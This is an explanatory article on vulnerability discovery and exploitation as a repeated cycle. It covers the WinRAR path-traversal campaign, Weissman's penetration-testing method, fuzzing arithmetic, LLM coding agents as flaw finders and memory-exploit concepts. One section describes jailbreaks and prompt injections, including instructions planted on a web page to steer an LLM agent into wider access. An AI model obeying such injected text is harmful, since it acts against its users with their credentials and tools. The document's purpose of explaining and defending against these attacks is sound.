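# Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as a repeated process, in ordinary software and in LLM systems

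## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the cycle that joins them

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system's design, code, configuration or operation that lets someone break the system's security rules. An exploit is an input, program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something those rules forbid. One exploit is seldom enough to get an attacker what they want, such as a company's customer records, so attackers repeat a find-and-exploit cycle in which they search for a vulnerability, exploit it, and search again from the position they have gained. Security engineers have worked with versions of this cycle since the early 1970s, and it also applies to systems built around large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots and AI assistants.

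### One flaw in a file archiver

WinRAR is a Windows program that packs files into a single archive and unpacks them. It should put the unpacked files in the folder the user chose. Until the summer of 2025, a specially made archive could make WinRAR also write hidden files elsewhere on the disk, while the user saw only one harmless-looking document. The vulnerability was the flaw in WinRAR's code that allowed this, a type called path traversal, and the exploit was the archive made to take advantage of it.

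ESET, a Slovak security company, found such an archive on 18 July 2025. RomCom, a Russia-aligned group, was emailing these archives, disguised as job applications, to financial, manufacturing, defence and logistics companies in Europe and Canada. One of the hidden files went into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in.

Privilege is what an account or program may read, change or run. The attacker starts with no privileges on the victim's machine. After the victim opens the archive, the attacker's program runs at the next login, with roughly the privileges of the person who logged in. This gives the attacker a foothold, a first position inside the system, which is rarely very useful on its own. RomCom's backdoor (a program that lets an outsider send commands to the machine) could collect saved passwords, list the installed software with its versions, and open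 connections to other computers on the network. Much of that is useful mainly for finding ways to gain further access. As far as ESET could tell from its own monitoring data, the emails in this campaign compromised none of their targets.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. ESET contacted WinRAR's developer on 24 July, and the developer put a fix into a public test version the same day and into the full release on 30 July. A vulnerability with no public patch is a zero-day, so RomCom's archives were zero-day exploits. Strictly, the zero-day period ended with the test version on 24 July, though most users wait for the full release. After the patch, the flaw was an n-day, meaning that it had been disclosed and patched but was still open on every machine without the patch. Judging by the number of known attackers, the flaw was exploited more as an n-day than as a zero-day.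 CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals and nation-state groups are exploiting a six-month old WinRAR defect* reports that, six months after the patch, Google's analysts had attributed attacks through this flaw to at least three criminal groups, four Russian state groups and one attacker based in China.

The flaw also has a public name, CVE-2025-8088. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. Partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The WinRAR record, the CVE Program's *Path traversal vulnerability in WinRAR* (2025), lists the affected versions (up to 7.12) and gives a short description and a severity score of 8.4 out of 10. It also states that an attacker needs no prior privileges but does need some action from the user. ESET assigned the record and published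 it on 8 August, nine days after the patch. Four days later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using.

The catalogue is growing fast. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, counted 49,972 new CVEs in 2025 and forecast about 59,000 as the most likely figure for 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By mid-November, the 2026 total was near 100,000, though the exact number varies by source. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning, while Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, treats the 100,000 mark as passed. These totals include only disclosed vulnerabilities. The WinRAR flaw, for example, was not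 in the public catalogue when RomCom sent its emails in July.

### The cycle as a procedure

At any moment an attacker holds some knowledge of the target and some privileges on it. The cycle adds to both.

1. Start from the knowledge and privileges in hand. The privileges may be none.
2. Form a guess about a flaw that someone in this position could reach.
3. Test the guess.
4. Add what the test gave: new privileges if the exploit worked, new knowledge either way.
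5. Stop if the goal is in hand, if the budget has run out, or if the defenders have noticed and shut the attacker out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Even a failed test rules something out, but a successful one changes which guesses are worth making, because a program running inside a network can reach files and services that outsiders can't. The attacker therefore doesn't need a single flaw that leads all the way to the target. Any flaw that gives them more useful access is enough for the current round. The attacker keeps what they have learned even if defenders take privileges back by changing a password or installing a patch.

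In some attacks, the attackers gain only information for several rounds and use it to prepare the next one. UC Davis' *Lecture 20* (2025), from a computer security course, describes a test of one corporation's defences against outsiders. The testers began with employees' names from the internet and a local branch's annual report, and worked out much of the company's organisation from them. They used this knowledge to persuade staff to send the internal telephone directory off-site. Next they posed as an executive's secretary and obtained the names of that week's new hires, guessing that nobody had properly warned new employees against giving passwords away. They then rang the new hires, claimed to be from the computer centre, and obtained logins and passwords. Only this last round gave them any privileges on the computers, and they used no software bug at any stage. The definition of a vulnerability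 has to include operation as well as code because the weakness here was in how the company operated.

RomCom had evidently done a round of this kind too. One of its hidden programs compared the computer's network name with a name written into its code and quit if they differed. ESET concluded from this that the attackers had studied that target in advance.

### Weissman's Flaw Hypothesis Methodology

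Clark Weissman turned this way of working into a method for testers in 1973, called the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology. Two decades later he wrote it up again as a guideline for the US Navy, in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (Weissman, 1995). He calls it the earliest and most widely used approach to penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its flaws. An ordinary test checks that software does what its specification promises. Flaws have no specification, so a penetration tester hypothesizes that the system can do some particular thing its designers never intended, then checks whether it can. The method has four stages.

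During flaw generation, the team studies the system, brainstorms, and writes each suspected flaw on its own sheet, drawing on sources such as flaws in similar systems.

In flaw confirmation, the team ranks its suspicions by the likelihood of the flaw, the damage it would allow and the work needed to check it. The team then does most of the checking by reading code and documents, and marks each suspicion true, false or untested. Weissman considers live tests expensive and reserves them mainly for flaws that are complex or depend on timing.

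In flaw generalization, the team looks for the underlying reason a confirmed flaw exists, and for other places where the same reason applies.

In flaw elimination, the team recommends repairs. Where a repair is impractical, it recommends controls outside the software, such as better physical protection.

Weissman expects four people working for six months on a weakly protected system to write about 1,000 sheets, assess the 400 with the highest priority and confirm 50 to 100 flaws, or one for every four to eight sheets assessed. These are a practitioner's planning figures from the mainframe era rather than measurements, but they suggest that most guesses are wrong even when experts have the design documents.

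Generalization turns the method from a list that the team works through once into a cycle, because each confirmed flaw is a source of new guesses. In a test of IBM's OS/VS2 operating system, the testers traced a simple coding error to a macro (a fragment of code that programmers write once and reuse) in a shared library, so the same flaw appeared wherever the macro did. Confirmed flaws also help the search when testers combine them. Weissman's testers met daily to review the flaws confirmed that day, and often found that one of moderate value became serious when combined with others, which he calls "beading". In the simplest case, from the UC Davis lecture, one flaw gives an outsider an ordinary account and a second lets any account holder take full privileges, so any outsider can gain full privileges.

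A fuller example in the same lecture is a class exercise on the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system for IBM mainframes, carried out with the computer centre's approval. The testers had an authorised account and wanted access to a protected region of memory that held, among other things, the privilege level of their running program. They found that the system checked the memory addresses a program gave it, but that one of those addresses could change between the check and its use. This let them write to the region. They still couldn't write to the memory holding the core of the operating system, which the hardware protected. But they could now change their program's privilege level, which determined whether it could make certain requests to the core, and one of those requests switched off the hardware protection. Making that request gave them complete control of the machine. This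 last step apparently needed no further bug, since the request worked as designed once the testers had given themselves the privilege to make it.

UC Davis now teaches the method with a separate information-gathering stage at the start and usually leaves out elimination, on the grounds that a system's designers are better placed than the testers to fix it. The testing guide from NIST, the US standards institute, keeps the feedback, with testers taking what they learn in the attack phase back to the discovery phase to form new hypotheses. According to the UC Davis lecture, three other published testing frameworks put too little emphasis on generalizing, but the method has weaknesses too. Its results depend heavily on how good the testers are, it offers no systematic way of covering a whole system, and a test can prove that vulnerabilities exist but not that none remain.

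### What testers want and what attackers want

Weissman describes a test in the early 1980s at a "highly sensitive agency" that thought its system was well protected. The testers had a week to reach a dummy file. Within the first hour they had found the flaws they expected, planted code to bypass the access controls and begun searching for the file. A patch they had inserted was off by a few bytes and made a terminal print endlessly, which alerted the agency's observer to what they were doing. The agency was convinced and stopped the test immediately.

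Weissman thinks hunting for the file wasted a good team, because the testers spent their effort preparing and debugging a break-in when they could have been finding more flaws. A tester is after flaws, "not booty", and wants as complete an inventory as the budget allows. Weissman thinks little of "hack and patch" as a way to secure a system, since the vendor must fix every flaw and the attacker needs only one. Once an attacker has a workable path, the other flaws matter only if that path closes. The attacker does have to build and debug the break-in, and do it quietly, but has every reason to skip the elimination stage and leave the flaw in place.

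Testers and attackers also stop for different reasons. Under Weissman's test plan, testers can stop after finding a set number of flaws, after a set time, on reaching a dummy target, or on a sufficient violation of the security policy, but most often they stop when resources run out. Attackers can run out of money too, but detection can also end their attempt, while for testers it is only awkward.

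### The parts of an LLM system

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) treat an LLM system as the model together with its prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, stored memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. The model takes in text and produces text. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Safeguards are the training and filtering meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or taking forbidden actions. Retrieved documents are web pages, emails or files that the surrounding software fetches and adds to the model's input. Tools are functions that this software carries out at the model's request, such as sending a message, querying a database or running code. Many tools need credentials, meaning passwords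 or access keys, which let the system act with the authority of a user or a company.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack on LLM systems. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarise. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak, but is more likely to be the victim when an injection comes through a web page or an email. The two overlap because injected text can itself be a jailbreak.

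What an attacker can gain depends on how much the developer has connected to the model. With a bare chatbot, it is mainly instructions or content that the model could produce but its safeguards are meant to refuse. This is an unusual protected resource because it isn't stored in a locked file. If the model is connected to documents, an attacker may also get private data, including other people's files and any credentials that a careless developer has left in the system prompt. If the model has tools, an attacker may be able to make it take actions, and the ordinary idea of privilege applies almost unchanged. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent (a model that carries out tasks through tools) with permission to write to a database. The remaining resource is paid computing. Every request costs somebody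 money, and an attacker can use that capacity at the owner's expense or simply run up the bill, which the survey calls a "denial-of-wallet" attack.

The cycle also occurs in LLM systems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user with access only to a text box, plants instructions on a public web page, waits for an LLM system to retrieve the page, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access.

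## Searching for a flaw

Most guesses about flaws are wrong, at least by Weissman's figures, so a searcher needs either better guesses or a faster way to test them. Reading code improves the guesses. Fuzzing, which runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs, makes each test so quick that it needs hardly any thought. Other methods start from a flaw someone else has already found.

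### Reading for broken assumptions

A reader starts from the source code and design documents, or from the program's behaviour if there is nothing else, and ends with a list of suspected flaws. The aim is to spot an assumption that an attacker could make false. Weissman lists the ten sources of suspicion that penetration testers had found most productive:

1. Past flaws in similar systems.
2. Unclear design. If the designers can't explain how the protection works, it probably has holes.
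3. Ways around a control that everything else relies on, such as the password checker. Testers draw a graph of the parts that the control depends on, then ask whether they could bypass, disable or deceive each one.
4. Interfaces that nobody designed completely, especially where the system and its users share memory. The address that changed between check and use on the Michigan Terminal System belongs here.
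5. Departures from the system's own security policy, such as a buffer that users can see but the policy leaves out.
6. Starting conditions that differ from the ones the designers assumed.
7. Oddities of the particular system. A manual may limit names to eight characters without saying what happens to a ninth.
8. Operating practices. Some systems arrived from the vendor with training accounts still switched on, including accounts for trainee security officers.
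9. The development environment, for instance debugging code that stayed in the released version.
10. Plain coding errors.

Weissman expects little from the tenth source, because such errors have no logic to them and many are typos. The other sources can produce results quickly. He quotes another team that found over twenty weaknesses in IBM's OS/VS2 in under ten person-hours and stopped only because it ran out of time. In his experience, though, a team's productivity falls off after about six months. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers evidence that teams find more when they work breadth-first, looking over many targets before going deep into any.

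People reading code miss flaws they don't think to look for, and a large program has more code than a team can read closely. Static analysers automate part of the job by checking code, without running it, against rules such as "text from a web form must not reach a database command unchecked". Their weakness is that rules written for all programs don't fit each program's conventions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran the widely used analyser CodeQL on a multimedia program called gpac and got 6,345 warnings about pointers (stored memory addresses) that might be empty. In a sample of 300, 76% were false alarms. The main reason was that 4,827 of the 6,345 warnings concerned functions that, by the project's conventions, never return an empty pointer.

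### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is well suited to finding errors that follow no logic, because a machine can try inputs without a reason for choosing them. Google has fuzzed its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that by 2020 this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects.

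The most successful fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the program each input reaches and use the record to choose what to try next. AFL and LibFuzzer, two popular ones, work roughly like this:

1. **Seed inputs.** A person supplies some ordinary inputs, such as a few small pictures for a program that reads images.
2. **Mutation.** The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random places, for example by flipping bits or deleting a stretch.
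3. **Execution.** It runs the program on the result. Small pieces of extra code, added when the program was compiled, record each branch that the run takes (a branch is a point where the program can go one way or another).
4. **Selection.** An input that took a new branch, or took an old one noticeably more often than before, joins the seeds. The fuzzer discards the rest and returns to step 2.
5. **Sorting crashes.** The fuzzer sets aside the inputs that crashed the program, and a person or another program groups them by cause.

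Most of the fuzzer's efficiency comes from the selection step. Suppose a program stops reading a file unless it begins with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so four random bytes have a 1 in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. The fuzzer then needs around 256 tries per byte, or about 1,000 in total (more in practice, since it also has to change the right place). But if the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct input reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it and the chance of passing is again 1 in 4.3 billion.

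Sorting is necessary because fuzzers hit the same mistakes repeatedly. The blog Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment with eight fuzzers on JasPer, an image library. Seven ran more than 1,500 times each, and together those runs exposed just 77 distinct coding mistakes. Many fuzzers also stop at the first crash, so a common mistake keeps ending the search early until someone fixes it.

A fuzzer also needs some sign that a run has gone wrong, such as a crash. Sanitizers, extra checks built into the test version of a program, provide another sign by stopping the program when it misuses memory in a way that might otherwise go unnoticed. WinRAR's path traversal would not have triggered either, because the program wrote a file to the wrong folder and kept running. To catch it, a fuzzer would have had to check for files written outside the folder the user chose.

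### The arithmetic of repeated trying

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has probability p = 0.001 of triggering a flaw, the chance of finding it is about 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. When p is small, it takes about 3/p tries to reach 95%. After n failures in a row, p is probably below 3/n. A million failures are therefore good evidence against a flaw that one input in 100,000 would trigger, but almost no evidence against a flaw that only one input in a billion would trigger.

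Irvine, in *Security*, gives an extreme case: a login system with a hidden back door that opens only for one eight-character name paired with one eight-character password. There are about 10³⁸ combinations, and she estimates that a billion fast machines would need 10¹⁴ years to test them all.

The formula overstates the chances when the tries share a reason to fail. Suppose half of the programs of some type contain a flaw that a random input triggers with probability 0.002, and the other half don't. The average p is still 0.001, but 3,000 tries on one program now succeed with a probability of about 50% rather than 95%, because no number of tries helps against a program without the flaw. Repeating one input is even less useful if the program always responds to it in the same way, because tries after the first can't change the result.

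In coverage-guided fuzzing, attempts are not independent, and this helps the searcher, because an input the fuzzer keeps can raise p for every input it later makes from it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives an example from running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. After ten minutes, the inputs had exercised 70.5% of the program's statements. A statistical forecast put the figure at 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%.

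### Why returns diminish

Some flaws in a program are harder to hit than others. Suppose one random input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in 100,000 the second and one in 10 million the third. A fuzzer then needs about 3,000, 300,000 and 30 million inputs for a 95% chance of hitting each one. After 30 million inputs, it will have hit the first flaw about 30,000 times.

In practice the searcher doesn't know these probabilities but still has to decide whether to continue. The time since the last discovery is a poor guide. Twelve hours into Böhme's run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had last found a new path through the program 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, which makes it look as though the search was speeding up.

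Böhme borrowed a better guide from ecologists, who have to judge how many species they haven't seen yet from the ones they have. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried

Suppose that 1,000 inputs have produced 40 different behaviours, eight of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is 8/1,000, or 1 in 125. Each of those eight behaviours came from a single input, which would have shown something new even if it had been tried last. Since this is true of 8 of the 1,000 inputs, 8/1,000 is a fair guess at the chance for input 1,001.

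After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs on libjpeg-turbo, and 447 of the paths it had found had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path, or one new path every minute and a half at the speed the fuzzer was running. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had come up exactly once in 124.8 million inputs. The estimated chance had fallen below one in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes, about a tenth of the earlier rate. Böhme let the fuzzer run for a week. The last six days raised the estimated share of paths found from about 98% to 99.7%, and libjpeg-turbo never crashed.

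Since most new paths don't crash, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new crash. It covers only the inputs that this fuzzer can make from these seeds, so another fuzzer might still find many new crashes. The chance is also per input, and AFL was trying more than a thousand inputs a second. The method assumes random sampling, which coverage guidance violates. To check how much this matters, Böhme fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

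### What more machines buy

Böhme and Falk asked how far extra computing power overcomes this. They ran LibFuzzer four times for six hours on each of 263 open-source programs, and twenty times on each of 25 programs known to contain a vulnerability. They also ran AFL on six programs for four days or, in one case, three months. The runs took over four years of processor time in total. They simulated larger numbers of machines by scaling the results. For twice the machines, they halved the recorded time of every discovery, which assumes that the machines share everything instantly and have no coordination overhead.

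Under that assumption, adding machines makes it much faster to find known flaws again. A search that took one machine nearly six hours would take 512 machines less than a minute. Finding new flaws is much harder, because each doubling of the machines added only about as many new vulnerabilities as the doubling before. If finding one more flaw takes one doubling, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times the machines. For the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this pattern explained over 97% of the variation in how many more vulnerabilities the fuzzer found.

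This happens because some flaws are less likely to turn up than others. If each flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before it, doubling the number of inputs finds roughly one more. Böhme and Falk note that the pattern disappears if all flaws are equally likely or only one is left. Progress also may not be smooth. On the XML library libxml2, AFL's coverage suddenly began to climb faster partway through the long run.

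Real machines do worse than the simulated ones. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their seeds did little better than 32 fuzzers with no guidance. The pattern also depends on the fuzzer staying the same. One researcher told Böhme and Falk that a better method can reduce the effort of reaching a given bug by orders of magnitude, for example by using a grammar of the input format to generate inputs that the program will accept and process. An attacker who repeats the defender's fuzzing on a similar scale should therefore expect few new flaws, and has more to gain from searching differently. These results don't imply that flaws run out, because that also depends on how many new ones programmers add.

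### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution deals with the four-byte comparison that defeats a fuzzer. It treats the program's input as an unknown and works through the code, collecting the conditions the input must meet to follow each path. A constraint solver then either finds an input that meets all the conditions for a path or proves that none exists. If a path requires an input x such that 3x + 7 = 1,000, a fuzzer may guess for a long time, while the solver returns x = 331 straight away.

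Böhme and Falk note that a tool of this sort ideally never produces two inputs for the same path, so the arithmetic of random trying doesn't apply to it. The difficulty is the number of paths, since forty yes-or-no branches in a row can give about a trillion, and loops add more. Solvers also fail on calculations designed to be hard to reverse, such as cryptographic ones, so Irvine's back door could stay hidden if its author stored the secret name and password in scrambled form. Like a fuzzer, the method also needs a definition of what counts as wrong. Searchers often combine the two, using the fuzzer to explore the easy paths quickly and the solver to get past conditions that stop the fuzzer.

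Some static analysers use a rougher version of the technique that follows paths without running the program, and they produce warnings instead of inputs that anyone can replay. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, one such tool, the Clang Static Analyzer, raised 146 warnings about the use of freed memory in two parts of the Linux kernel, but only two of the warnings were real.

### Starting from someone else's flaw

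Anyone can locate a patched flaw by comparing the versions of the program from before and after the patch, such as WinRAR 7.12 and its successor. The changed lines are public in open-source software, but a compiled program requires a tool that turns the machine code back into readable instructions, matches up the functions of the two versions, and lists the ones that differ. If the new version checks the length of some field and the old one didn't, the comparison shows where the flaw was and what kind of input triggered it.

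Patch comparison gives an attacker an n-day, and criminals now automate parts of the process. It does not directly reveal flaws that the patch doesn't touch. A security fix is also fairly hard to find, at least for a human reader, when the update mixes it with hundreds of other changes.

A rough idea of what a flaw involves may be enough to find it, even without a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an open-source flaw was about and used his own AI agents to find it before the public patch came out. This is one person's account of one flaw, but it is consistent with how much a hint about where to look narrows the search.

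Searching for variants, other flaws with the same cause as a known one, is Weissman's flaw generalization. Today a searcher can write the faulty pattern as a query and run it over millions of lines of code. The query finds repetitions of the pattern but misses variants that look different on the surface. KNighter, a research tool, has a language model turn the fix for one flaw into an automatic checker for others. Li and colleagues used it to build checkers from 18 earlier fixes and tried them on 110 known memory flaws in other code. The checkers found none, partly because they looked for standard memory-release functions, while many projects use their own. On the current code of Linux's network drivers, KNighter gave 48 warnings, of which nine were real. With a newer model writing the checkers, it gave 265 warnings, of which 12 were real.

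### Language models as readers

Suppose an online shop shows a customer an order when given its number, but never checks that the order belongs to that customer. Anyone can read other people's orders by changing the number. This logic flaw is hard to find automatically because the program does exactly what its code specifies, so a fuzzer detects no error and a solver has no broken condition to solve for. A human reader notices it because the function's name, the comments and the rest of the shop show what the code is for. A language model can use the same clues. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also search on their own. They look for suspicious function names, open the files, follow calls between functions and run commands to test an idea, which comes close to combining Weissman's flaw generation and confirmation in one tool.

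Li and colleagues compared both agents with older tools, first on 265 known vulnerabilities and then on the current code of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Tool | Known flaws found (of 265) | Warnings on current code | False alarms, C/C++ | False alarms, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 | 44 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 192 | 131 | 74% | 82% |
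| CodeQL | 37 | 6,874 | 86% | 77% |

The study didn't include flaws like the one in the shop, but it did include path traversal, which doesn't crash anything either. Claude Code found 44 of the 49 known cases in Java programs, Codex found 37, and CodeQL found 16. All of these flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The current code was mostly newer than that data, and in it Codex found about 35 real flaws and Claude Code about 28. Claude Code also raised about a hundred false alarms, because it tended to report suspicious places before working out whether the program could reach them in a dangerous state.

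These false-alarm rates may be biased towards Codex, which came out best, because Codex also labelled the warnings as real or false. People rechecked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them, so a large bias seems unlikely. But Codex produced only 44 warnings, so a few wrong labels would noticeably change its rates.

Both agents did worse in long files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both missed a memory leak because they hadn't noticed the project's own function for reserving memory. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of such functions, Codex went from finding 34 of 50 known leaks to 45, and Claude Code from 40 to 48. How a tool used its model mattered even more. GPT-5.4 found 66 of the 110 known C and C++ flaws when it explored freely as Codex, but only two inside RepoAudit, a research tool that takes the model through a fixed series of prompts. Agents can also fail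 because their model is weak. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested agents built on freely available models, including the older Llama 3.1, and reported "disastrously low accuracy" after 10 to 12 hours of scanning.

The most expensive run in the study by Li and colleagues cost $1,247.66 for a single project. It used the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 rather than either of the two agents. Checking the warnings can cost more than producing them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which looked at warnings in a company setting, puts manual review at about 20 minutes per warning. At that rate, reviewing Claude Code's 131 warnings would take around 44 hours, and reviewing CodeQL's 6,874 would take nearly 2,300 hours. Review by a language model cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning and took at most two minutes.

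Newer models have made this shortage of checking worse. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. That false-alarm rate is much lower than Claude Code's, but it may not hold for the rest. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May 2026, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the candidates, and maintainers had made 97 fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds "something fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

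Attackers feel this shortage less, since they can stop checking at the first warning that leads to a working exploit.

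## Turning a flaw into a working exploit

A crash proves that a program has a flaw, but an attacker usually gains nothing from it beyond stopping the program. To gain more, the attacker has to keep the program running after the flaw is triggered and make it do something useful to them. Even experts can misjudge whether this is possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) report that the developers of Apache, a widely used web server, believed for several days that a certain memory flaw could only cause crashes on 32-bit machines. They changed their minds when a group called Gobbles released a working exploit.

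### Dullien's weird machines

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien explains why this is so hard to judge. He treats the program the developer meant to write as a machine with a usually enormous set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Its specification includes security properties, such as "nobody obtains a stored secret without knowing or guessing its password". The real program imitates this intended machine on an ordinary computer. At any moment, the computer's memory should either match a state of the intended machine or be in transition from one such state to the next. Dullien calls any other condition a weird state.

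A program in a weird state keeps applying its usual steps to data they were never meant for. Each new input still changes the program's state, so whoever chooses the inputs is in effect programming a different computer, with instructions that nobody designed or documented. This computer is called a "weird machine". Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* says exploit researchers were already using the term before Dullien's paper.

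His definition of exploitation assumes that the attacker can get the program from certain normal states into a weird one. Exploitation then consists of choosing the right normal state (setup), entering the weird state (instantiation), and sending inputs that drive the weird machine until it violates a security property of the intended machine (programming). A crash alone meets this definition only if availability was one of the security properties.

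Dullien illustrates the definition with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends a correct password gets the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so each guess at a particular password should have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Dullien lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, and flip a single bit almost anywhere in its memory.

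One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record takes up three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attack goes like this:

1. **Setup.** The attacker stores and retrieves pairs of their own until their records sit in a convenient order, with the last one just before the defender's.
2. **Instantiation.** They flip one bit in an address, so that it points one cell too far along.
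3. **Programming.** The server now reads the attacker's last record shifted by one cell. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, and takes the next cell, which holds the defender's password, for an address. The attacker sends their own secret as a password. The server deletes the misread record and, in doing so, overwrites the defender's password with an address that the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that address as a password and receives the defender's secret.

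The other version keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning every time. Dullien proves that the bit flip barely helps an attacker here, because an attacker without it could do as well with at most 10,000 extra requests, few compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords. Both versions have the same specification and face the same attacker, but only the linked list stores addresses that a bit flip can corrupt.

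The proof covers a 45-line program and a single flipped bit, and no comparable proof exists for a web browser. Dullien thinks that a program's complexity helps attackers, and that they can exploit most flaws if they have enough time to prepare. His view is based on experience as a practitioner rather than on measurement.

### Reading, writing and redirecting

Real memory flaws rarely let an attacker do something as precise as flip a bit of their choice. In a buffer overflow, the program copies input into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. In a use-after-free, the program keeps using memory after releasing it, when it may already hold the attacker's data. The exploit writer tries to turn such flaws into a few reliable but limited capabilities, which Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) calls "exploitation primitives".

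- **Reading memory** can reveal passwords and encryption keys, as well as the addresses the attacker needs for the other two powers.
- **Writing memory** lets the attacker change a value that the program relies on. The testers of the Michigan Terminal System had this power when they raised their own program's privilege level.
- **Redirecting execution** makes the program jump to instructions of the attacker's choosing. A program keeps in memory the address to return to when its current function ends, and an attacker who can overwrite that address decides what runs next.

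These powers are often clumsy. Dartmouth gives the example of a memory corruption that puts the right value in the right place but has side effects, which the attacker must correct with further corruptions. Otherwise, the program may crash before the exploit finishes.

Dullien thinks attackers like to redirect execution because it lets them leave the weird machine and program the processor itself, which has well-understood instructions. But they don't always need to. The secret leaked from the toy server without any redirection, so a defence that only prevents redirection would not have helped.

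Logic flaws often need none of these powers. An attacker can exploit the online shop that never checks whose order it is showing by sending an ordinary request with someone else's order number in it. This requires no memory addresses, crashes nothing and works every time. Dullien's paper is about memory flaws, but his terms fit this case too. The first weird state already breaks the security property, so the attacker has nothing left to program. RomCom's WinRAR exploit didn't need to corrupt memory either.

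### How defences add steps

In early buffer-overflow exploits, a single input could both supply the attacker's instructions and overwrite the return address to point to them. Operating systems have since adopted several defences, called mitigations, that make such flaws harder to exploit without removing them.

**Non-executable memory** prevents a program from both writing to and running code from the same region of memory. Injected instructions need a region that allows both, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) explains. The attacker can still redirect execution, but only to existing code, such as the standard library that comes with almost every program, and they have to know where that code is.

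**Address randomization** loads the program, its libraries and its data at unpredictable addresses. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* describes it as one of the most widely deployed memory defences, and most modern Linux systems enable it by default. An attacker must discover or guess an address before redirecting execution is useful.

**Sandboxes.** A sandbox runs a risky part of a program with very few privileges. A browser might sandbox the part that processes web pages. An attacker who takes over that part still can't open the user's files, and needs another flaw, in the sandbox or the operating system, to get out.

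Against all three defenses, an attack that used to take one step takes at least four. The attacker must leak an address, work out where the useful code is, redirect execution to it, and escape from the sandbox. The leak and the escape may each require a separate vulnerability, so even an exploit for a single program can be a small exploit chain.

Dullien has doubts about defences that block only one technique. Once an attacker finds a way around such a defence, they can reuse it on the same target, so the extra work may be needed only once. He prefers defences that detect corrupted memory and stop the program quickly, however the attacker planned to use the corruption.

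### The arithmetic of guessing an address

An attacker who can't leak an address can guess it. If k bits of the address are unpredictable and all values are equally likely, there are 2ᵏ possible layouts. The number of guesses needed depends on whether the layout changes between guesses.

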